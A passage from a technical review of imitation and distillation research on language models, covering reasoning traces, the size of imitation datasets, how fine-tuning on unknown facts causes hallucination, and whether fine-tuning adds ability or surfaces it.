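A low loss also doesn't show that the student learned much. When Griot and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on bare answers, its final training loss was 0.289, compared with 0.314 on full traces, but it did far worse on the tests. They also truncated full traces to the length of their compressed rewrites, so the two datasets had the same number of examples and almost exactly the same number of tokens. The truncated traces always produced the lower loss, but Llama 3.1 8B learned substantially less from them than from the compressed ones, as did the 0.8B student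 when trained with LoRA. The 9B and 20B students learned about equally well from both.

### Orca's reply to the Berkeley paper

In June 2023, within weeks of the Berkeley preprint, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft disputed its conclusion in *Orca*. They argued that earlier imitation models had learned style without reasoning because their training answers were mostly short and simple. To get the teacher models to explain their answers, they took tasks from the FLAN collection and put one of 16 standing instructions before each, such as to think step by step and justify the answer. They collected about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, and fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT's responses and then on GPT-4's.

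They tested the resulting model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that earlier language models had done poorly on, and on AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT. No model's prompt included sample questions.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca 13B | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

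Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT's. Orca and Vicuna were both built on LLaMA 13B, so the base model can't explain the difference between them. On AGIEval, Orca scored 5.5 points lower than ChatGPT, and GPT-4 scored much higher than either on both tests.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that imitation can't improve reasoning scores, but it doesn't show that the explanations were responsible. Orca had about 85 times as many examples as Vicuna, some of them from a better teacher, and FLAN's tasks look much more like benchmark questions than ShareGPT's conversations do. Volume made some difference by itself, since a version trained only on GPT-4's million responses scored about 4.5 points lower on AGIEval. Isolating the effect of the explanations requires training the same student with and without them.

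### The same student with and without the working

Allouah and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers alone, and other copies on the text that three commercial models wrote while solving the problems. They averaged each score over three runs.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
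| Traces from Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Adding the intermediate steps to the training examples raised the GSM8K score by about 50 points. The paper's GSM8K training set has only about 5,200 problems, so the gain didn't come from a large dataset.

The teachers' text appears as "traces" in the appendix but as "summaries" in the main text. The students were probably copying something closer to the brief explanation of the plane problem than to the thousand-token version. Full traces from DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, a much smaller and older teacher, brought the same student to about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. Scores therefore depended heavily on whether the examples included the working, and very little on which of these four teachers wrote it.

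On MATH, by contrast, the commercial models' traces added only 1 to 5 points to the scores from bare answers. The paper's MATH training set has 5,000 problems, and a limit of about a thousand tokens would cut many hard solutions short. A 3B model can learn harder mathematics, since Qin and colleagues brought a 3B Llama model to 54.3% on MATH with 3.2 million worked solutions. A few thousand traces were enough for grade-school arithmetic but far too few for MATH, so the number of examples still matters when they contain worked solutions.

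Griot and colleagues' experiment covers all three ways of writing the plane problem: bare answers, compressed traces and full traces. These are the accuracies with LoRA, using traces from the larger Qwen teacher and compressed versions by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Student | Answers only | Compressed traces | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
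| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% |

The differences are much smaller than on GSM8K, because many of the questions are multiple choice and a model can often answer them from memory. Even so, compressed traces gave the smallest student 84% of the advantage that full traces gave it over bare answers, and gave the other two students 45% and 60%. The first few lines of reasoning seem to help more than the many pages that follow, though those pages also help.

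The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* reports a similar comparison by researchers at IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B Qwen2.5 maths model on long and short chains of reasoning. The students trained on long chains performed better and improved more in later reinforcement learning. But Li and colleagues found that long chains can be worse than short ones for students below about 3B parameters.

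### How much of the low score was format

Llama 3.2 3B's untuned score of 0.8% on GSM8K is about ten right answers out of 1,319. The model can probably solve more than that, since the older LLaMA 7B scored 11.0% in Yuan and colleagues' tests with eight worked examples in the prompt. The untuned score mostly reflects how the base model responds when it hasn't been shown what to do, so the roughly seventyfold rise from 0.8% to 54.8% is a poor measure of improvement.

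Part of the problem may be where the answer appears, because the marking program looks for the final number in a particular place. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) marked one model's answers to MATH-500 with two such programs and got scores of 55.0% and 82.2%. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives Llama 3.2 models an extra instruction on how to phrase the last line, to improve their scores. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trains Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with a reward of 20 points for a correct answer anywhere in the response and 100 for one in the proper place.

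Training on questions and answers should have corrected where the student model put its answers, since the training data contained thousands of answers in the expected form. This training added less than 3 points on GSM8K, so unless it went wrong, misplaced answers account for little of the later 50-point gain.

Training on bare answers can go wrong, however. When Griot and colleagues did this while updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA, Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 0.1%, far below what random guessing would get on a test made up largely of multiple-choice questions. The model had stopped ending its answers, and 99.9% of them ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens. The 9B model had the same fault and fell to 55.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote only two tokens per answer and scored 18.1%. Judging by accuracy alone, a reader would greatly overestimate how much the traces had taught. Griot and colleagues'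 students didn't collapse when trained with LoRA, so this kind of failure is less likely in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, who also used LoRA.

The remaining, subtler sense of format is the habit of writing out steps before answering. Traces teach a student this habit, while bare answers train it to skip the steps. If Llama 3.2 3B could already carry out the steps when prompted to, much of the gain came from getting it to do so unprompted. The comparison lacks the obvious control of putting a few worked solutions in the untuned model's prompt.

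Evidence from other papers is mixed. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reports that a smaller base model, OLMo-2 1B, often wrote coherent, correctly formatted GSM8K answers before any fine-tuning, but got them wrong. In *AdaSTaR* (2025), methods that train a model on its own correct solutions failed to improve Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so the researchers switched to Qwen2.5 3B. If the Llama model had lacked only a habit, this training should have been a good way to acquire it. But self-training can fail for other reasons, and neither result shows how many problems the untuned model could have solved with help.

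The comparison establishes that the traces were far better training data than bare answers. On a cautious reading, an unknown but probably large share of the 50 points was ability that the base model already had in some form.

### From twelve thousand traces to 1.2 million

OpenThoughts is the most thorough public study of what to put in reasoning data. Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and ended with 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Three of their experiments together show how scores changed with the amount of this data:

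| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

The 12,000 traces averaged 11,593 tokens each, or 139 million tokens in total. The largest Berkeley dataset was about the same size, at 150 million tokens, but the benchmark curves there were flat, while training on these traces more than doubled the AIME score. The students and tests differ, and this student went through its data about five times instead of once, but the contrast still suggests that token count alone is a poor measure of imitation data.

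Gains from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples depended on the subject. The AIME 2024 score rose by 15 points and the programming score by 21, while the MATH-500 score had almost no room left to rise. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the student's release, the score went from 8.0% with no examples to 41.0% with 100,000 and 53.3% with all 1.2 million. The score didn't improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a multiple-choice set of expert questions (12.7% before, 10.2% after). Guha and colleagues warn that their curves have dips and jumps, which retraining and retesting on the same data didn't fully explain.

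The scores in the GPQA column may be unreliable. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained student's 24.6% is about what guessing would give, which suggests that the test was failing to register its answers. The same doubt applies to one of the paper's headline results, a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA over DeepSeek's 7B student. Guha and colleagues measured that student at 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to less than 5 points.

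### Choices that mattered more than volume

The project's previous dataset had about a million examples, nearly as many as the final one. A student trained on it scored 38.7% on AIME 2025, 14.6 points below a student trained on the final dataset. Increasing the final dataset twelvefold, from 100,000 examples, raised the score by 12.3 points. The better recipe therefore improved the AIME score slightly more than the twelvefold increase in data did. That doesn't hold for programming, where a student scored 56.3% with a million of the older examples and 43.7% with 100,000 of the newer ones.

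Guha and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on AM, a public dataset of 1.4 million examples. The model averaged 42.1% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 55.3% when trained on the slightly smaller OpenThoughts set.

They varied one choice at a time to find out which were responsible, keeping the dataset at 31,600 examples. The source of the questions mattered most. With R1 answering all the questions, the model trained on the best source of maths questions averaged 58.8% on the maths benchmarks, while the one trained on the weakest averaged 38.6%. Choosing harder questions, or those that drew longer answers from another model, added several more points.

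Changing the teacher also had a large effect. On maths data, students of QwQ-32B averaged 71.6%, compared with 64.8% for students of R1 and 49.0% for students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on several of the benchmarks, by 23 points on one set of engineering entrance questions. These results provide the measurements missing from Lambert's remark about unexpected teachers. In a separate trial using the same 1,000 questions from the s1K dataset, students trained on R1's answers scored 95.4% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for those trained on Claude 3.7's.

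Several popular precautions made no difference or did harm:

- Mixing 16 sources of code questions gave an average of 36.4% over all the benchmarks, while using only the best two gave 41.3%.
- Asking the teacher 16 times about each question worked about as well as collecting 16 times as many questions.
- Discarding maths answers that a GPT model judged wrong led to 61.4% on maths, against 64.8% for discarding answers at random.

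The last result seems odd at first. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many good steps, or the filter may have removed the hardest questions, which are the most likely to have wrong answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In an earlier version of the dataset, checking the answers hurt the 7B student but helped the 32B one.

The traces mattered as much as any other factor. Guha and colleagues took the 12,000 examples from the table above and removed the passages in which the teacher reconsiders its work, which they identified by cues such as "wait". This shortened the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328.

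| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 stripped traces | 5.0% | 61.8% | 31.5% | 19.2% |
| 12,000 full traces | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |

On three of the four tests, the student did worse after training on the stripped traces than it had before training, though the questions and their number were the same. Guha and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is essential. They may be right, but the procedure deleted 97% of the text, which must have included many ordinary reasoning steps. The remaining text may often have lacked the middle of the argument, and Griot and colleagues' cut-off traces had a similar weakness.

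Keeping only the shorter traces, and leaving those intact, hurt performance less. The student scored 22.0% on AIME with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 16.7% with a limit of 2,048. Such limits also reduce the number of examples and skew them toward easy questions, so they don't isolate the effect of length either.

### Exact traces compared with what users see

Companies that sell access to reasoning models usually show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, so it matters how much more a student would learn from the exact trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes an internal study of this question for cybersecurity skills.

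Every training run started from the same pretrained student, so the base model could not affect the comparison. The baseline data included everything a user normally sees, which is the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. OpenAI then tested how much more cyber capability transferred when the student also had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

OpenAI's baseline is demanding because it already includes summaries of the reasoning and a record of the teacher's actions, whereas Allouah and colleagues compared examples that show working with examples that show none. A model may learn a good deal about cybersecurity from a log of commands and their results, even without commentary. Any advantage of the exact traces must come from what the summaries and the record leave out, such as rejected approaches and the reasons for rejecting them. OpenAI considers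 traces especially valuable as training data because they can contain information missing from the final answer.

Griot and colleagues published results on compressed traces, which are roughly comparable to summaries. Students trained on full traces scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than those trained on traces compressed by Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the student and the teacher. The tests were exam questions unrelated to cybersecurity, and the difference might be larger on long tasks with many decisions.

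OpenAI is also concerned about indirect transfer, in which a student trained on many harmless coding and defensive-security outputs picks up skills that apply to attacks, but not the safeguards that restrict the teacher. If this happens, the subject labels on the examples, like the number of examples, are a poor guide to what the student learns.

### What is left of the 2023 finding

The data curves were flat because of ShareGPT-Mix and the tests, not because of imitation itself. OpenThoughts scores rose steeply over a range of data in which the Berkeley scores barely moved, and the OpenThoughts traces supplied what ordinary chat answers lack. Gudibande and colleagues had partly allowed for this by calling for better and more diverse data as well as more of it. Their advice on quality has held up very well, but their advice on diversity has held up less well within maths and code, where two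 good sources beat sixteen. Those tests are weak evidence about copying a teacher across every kind of request.

A better base model does not always help more than imitation data. Guha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same 100,000 examples. Training raised Llama's AIME 2025 score by 30 points and Qwen's by 33, and the two trained models finished 11 points apart. In this comparison, the data had about three times as large an effect as the choice of starting model.

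But the starting model did matter. Llama gained 41 points on MATH-500 and Qwen gained 18, yet Llama still finished 5 points behind, at 83.8%. The two were level on LiveCodeBench. So even a developer with excellent traces should look for the base model that is best at the subject.

The Berkeley group's warning about style also holds, as does its narrower finding that more examples don't help with things the examples don't contain. Traces contain methods, and training on them has raised scores on problems that a method can solve. Even 1.2 million traces didn't change scores on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, many of which depend on specialised knowledge.

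## Why fine-tuning adds few new facts

A student model has to learn facts more or less one at a time. Learning the capital of Tanzania doesn't help it with the capital of Belize, whereas a method for solving one equation also works on others. Fine-tuning is a slow way to add facts, and it can also make the model less reliable about facts it had already learned.

### How imitation can teach guessing

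The basic argument is older than ChatGPT. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considered an imitator that has less information than the person it copies. The person rarely asks a question or admits doubt, because they know the answer. The imitator learns to do so just as rarely. When it lacks the answer, copying the person means picking something plausible and then acting as if it were known. Gao puts this as

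$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is the missing information and $x$ is what the imitator writes. Sampling from $P(x)$ is the same as drawing $h$ from the imitator's own beliefs and then writing what someone who had really observed $h$ would write.

John Schulman made a similar argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on facts stored during pretraining. Training on a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches a model that has stored the answer to output what it has stored. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model has never come across *Solo*, it learns to produce a title anyway.

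Here is how this works in the imitation loss. Suppose the question is "Where is Benedict located?" and the teacher correctly answers Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. The student doesn't know. Before fine-tuning it names a place half the time and otherwise admits that it isn't sure, and when it names a place it is right 2% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) Its loss on the teacher's answer is

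$$-\log 0.5 \;-\; \log 0.02 \;\approx\; 0.7 + 3.9$$

Training can reduce the first term by making the student more willing to name a place, and that willingness carries over to every question of the same kind. It can reduce the second term only by memorising where Benedict is. After training on thousands of such questions, the student might name a place 99% of the time. Asked about a new town it knows equally little about, it would be right 2% of the time instead of 1%, and wrong 97% of the time instead of 49%.

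Schulman predicted that models like Alpaca would hallucinate more because their teacher has more facts than they do. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that developers may not want to imitate better models at all. The argument applies less to reasoning traces, which include much of what the final answer depends on. But Gao points out that it extends beyond facts, since an imitator that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

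### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing this requires knowing which facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions. For each prompt they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

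| Group | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | top answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | top answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | top answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer right | 36% |

The Benedict question is one of their unknowns. PaLM's guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico.

They fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions at a time, varying the share of unknown ones, and continued for 50 passes through the data. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By the fiftieth pass it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had got worse:

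| Training examples | Test accuracy at its peak | After 50 passes | Highly known test questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last row shows that after learning about 6,000 new facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the new facts did not simply overwrite the old answers to the same questions.

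Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a linear fit:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown examples. The fit is decent ($R^2 = 0.86$) but rough. For a fully learned set that is half known and half unknown, the fit predicts 36.4% accuracy, and the actual figure was 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions missing from the training data. For example, learning the locations of places made the model somewhat worse at naming who founded a company.

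Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when accuracy peaked, because the model had barely learned them by then. The Berkeley imitation models made only one pass through their training data, so they probably learned few of ChatGPT's facts and lost little accuracy from doing so. Learning new facts is therefore an unlikely explanation for their lower scores on Natural Questions, and answer format is a better one.

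Factual scores can also rise without the model learning new facts. In the same experiment, training on "maybe known" examples instead of "highly known" ones raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. The model got better at producing answers it had previously produced only some of the time. The gain from targeted imitation on Natural Questions may be another example.

One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong without relabelling. Relabelling therefore avoided about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost.

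Relabelling and filtering both require first testing the student on every fact, which is easy for one-line answers but much harder for long ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers, but they note that Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Guessing or interference

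Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and found the same pattern. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left the new facts out of the training data, this accuracy stayed at about 96%.

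They then tested whether a habit of guessing caused the damage. If it did, any unfamiliar fact should do about the same damage. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others with random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million realistic names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while learning the codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, replacing more of each realistic name with random characters steadily reduced the damage, from 10.3 points to 2.1.

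Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. A shortage of storage space doesn't fit the results, since the codes should take up just as much room.

This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had, but Gao and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model was right before fine-tuning, so their experiment mostly doesn't test that part of the argument. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study that supports it, by Katie Kang and others, including two of the Berkeley authors. The study found that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples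 during fine-tuning. Both mechanisms probably contribute to hallucination.

Interference has a fairly simple remedy. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on new facts, with a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. The loss of known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones.

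They also tested the penalty on real imitation data, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on a set of held-out facts by 2.6 points, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 3.1 points. The penalty didn't hurt the model's ratings as an assistant. Broad imitation therefore need not damage a student's knowledge, though avoiding damage falls far short of acquiring the teacher's knowledge.

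### How many facts fit in an imitation dataset

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how much a student model could learn. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice, so picking one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies with details such as birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They had generated these details at random, so they could calculate that each person's details contained about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. They then worked out from each model's loss how many bits it had stored.

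Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, across several architectures, stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and mixing in seven junk tokens for every useful token cut that by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced this last loss to a factor of 2.

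An imitation dataset can be measured in the same units. A model's loss on a text, expressed in bits, is the amount of information the text holds beyond what the model could already predict. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the typical figure at around 1 bit per token, and treats the total loss over the first pass as an upper limit on what a model needs to memorise the dataset. Assuming a more generous 1.5 bits per token, the largest Berkeley dataset compares with its 13B student as follows:

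| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the imitation data | 150 million tokens × 1.5 bits | 28 MB |
| Storage ceiling of the student | 13 billion parameters × 2 bits | 3.3 GB |

The imitation dataset contains less than 1% of the information the student model could store. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT had only 1 GB more knowledge than LLaMA, the dataset could contain at most 3% of the difference.

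Most of the 28 MB isn't factual information. At 1.5 bits per token, an average ShareGPT answer of 358 tokens contains about 540 bits, of which a birth city would account for 7.6. The rest is largely word choice, order and layout, which the student also has to predict.

The need for repetition limits new facts even more. Each of the invented biographies is roughly 75 tokens long, so 150 million tokens could show the student 20,000 people 100 times each. Those people's details total about 0.12 MB. Ordinary chat data would teach fewer new facts, because it rarely repeats an obscure fact even twice.

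These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The 1.5 bits per token is a guess. At 1 bit the dataset would hold 19 MB, and at 2 bits 38 MB.
- The 2 bits per parameter comes from much smaller models and artificial text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits, which would raise the student's ceiling to 5.9 GB.
- A pretrained model may need far fewer than 100 exposures. PaLM 2-S learned every unknown fact within 50 passes, at least well enough to answer the training question.
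- The ceiling is not free space. Pretraining may already have filled much of it.

None of these changes the main conclusion, because the gap between the dataset and the ceiling is a factor of more than 100.

Too little information to teach a model many facts can still change its behaviour a great deal. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning supplies about 1 bit per attempt, because the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. By that count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, received about 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 MB. The 12,000 OpenThoughts traces also had their effect with no more tokens than the Berkeley dataset.

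### Adding facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning can add facts, but it takes many more tokens than the facts themselves contain, and repeating the same text works poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model can memorise a biography in one fixed wording and still be almost unable to answer questions about it. Training on many rewordings of each biography solves this and takes up little or no extra storage capacity in the model.

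Developers have long used continued pretraining, which means training further on ordinary documents, to teach models whole fields such as medicine or law. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that this often takes more than 100 billion tokens and doesn't work well on small collections of documents. Both that paper and *SPA* (2026) therefore use a model to expand a small collection into a much larger synthetic one, then train on the larger collection.

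The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store them. Retrieval was hard to beat until recently, but Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) beat it in *Synthetic Mixed Training* by training on a mixture of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers. On questions about 265 fictional stories, their Llama 3.1 8B model outperformed retrieval by a relative 4.4%. Across two models and three benchmarks, the method beat retrieval in five of six cases. Combining the two worked better still, outperforming retrieval alone by an average of 9.1%.

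The mixture helps because the model learns different things from the two kinds of text. Questions about medical records improved its scores on the stories, though less than questions about the stories did. The medical questions contained none of the relevant facts, so the model must have learned something from them about how to recall the text it was trained on.

The amount of data needed to learn new facts depends on the quality of the base model. Han and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that a 14B Qwen3 model needs synthetic text amounting to 102 times the original stories to match retrieval, while a 1.7B model needs 813 times, so a model about eight times larger needs about an eighth of the data. Both figures are extrapolations, since the comparison of model sizes stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 times the length of the stories. Even the 14B model would need roughly 180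 million tokens, more than the entire Berkeley dataset, to learn the contents of 265 stories.

These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning can't teach facts, but they don't offer much help to someone copying a chatbot. Han and colleagues had the documents and could generate as many variations as they liked. A developer with only a teacher to query has to work out which facts the student lacks, ask about each in many ways, and find a way to catch the teacher's mistakes. When the facts are already written down, it is usually easier to train on the documents or let the model look up the facts than to query a teacher.

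## Whether fine-tuning adds ability or surfaces it

People who say that a model's capabilities are fixed in pretraining could mean any of three things:

- The base model already has the ability, and will show it given a suitable prompt or enough attempts.
- Bringing the ability out takes very little information.
- No fine-tuning can take a model beyond what pretraining gave it.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who can divide but has never heard the rule for leap years can learn it from two sentences. Those sentences contain very little information, but before reading them the person could have given the right answers only by luck, however they were prompted. The same person could also learn things that take years. Researchers often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three, so they are worth testing separately.

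### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), released the same month as the Berkeley preprint. The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all of its capabilities in pretraining. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, which they call alignment.

LIMA is a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. LIMA is therefore not an imitation model, though the hypothesis would apply to imitation in the same way.

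In comparisons on 300 prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Because the LIMA and Alpaca training sets differ in both quality and size, the researchers tested quantity alone by training LLaMA 7B on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT's grades for the models' helpfulness stayed flat as the data increased up to 16-fold.

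A smaller experiment is perhaps more persuasive. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in ten test chats 45% of its replies were excellent. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the data, the share rose to 76%. Thirty conversations can't contain much about how to converse, so the model must already have had most of this ability.

All of these results measure how good an answer looks to a rater, and ratings of chat also levelled off early in the Berkeley experiment. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and found that they helped much less with mathematics. The LIMA paper's evidence supports the hypothesis for conversation, but the "capabilities" in the hypothesis include much more than conversation.

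### Changing the prompt and leaving the model alone

If the base model already has the ability, fine-tuning should be unnecessary. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first checked how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words, then tried to do without fine-tuning.

Researchers had a fine-tuned model answer questions. At each token of an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, the base model Llama 2 7B ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In the three pairs of models they compared, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of those were words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed,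 the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first.

This comparison makes the base model look closer to the fine-tuned model than it is, because at every position it predicts the next token from text the fine-tuned model has already written. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict from the ones before. In a 300-token answer, 6% is 18 tokens, and in a maths solution the choice between multiplying and dividing may depend on one of them. The percentages therefore can't show that fine-tuning is superficial. The kind of word that changed is better evidence, but only for the chat questions the researchers used.

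Their next step was to write a prompt, called URIAL, that makes a base model behave like an assistant. It contains general instructions and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, and it takes up 1,011 tokens. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored their safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Official fine-tuned version |
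|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than fine-tuning on the two stronger base models and slightly worse on the weakest. Fine-tuning also sometimes made answers worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral 7B with the prompt correctly gave the new name, while the official fine-tuned version said the company hadn't changed it.

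Lin, Ravichander and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where the open models they tested were weak with or without the URIAL prompt. But their results clearly show that the base models could already write polite, well-organised answers to ordinary questions.

### Counting many attempts

A base model may also have an ability that it uses only occasionally. Researchers look for this by sampling many answers to the same question and checking whether any is correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts is

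$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The pass@k score on a benchmark is the average of this over all its questions. It can rank two models in the opposite order from their ordinary accuracy, as a small example from Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of solving question 2 | 90% | 50% |
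| Chance of solving question 3 | 0.3% | 50% |
| Average with one attempt | 60% | 50% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 85% | 100% |

With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the first two questions, so the score depends on the third. Model A solves it with probability 1 − 0.997²⁵⁶, or about 54%. At large $k$, pass@k mostly measures performance on the hardest questions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In mathematics, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Results for code and for questions about images were similar. On one maths benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In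 one of the group's own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, which counts as surfacing here. The training can also make some rare solutions disappear.

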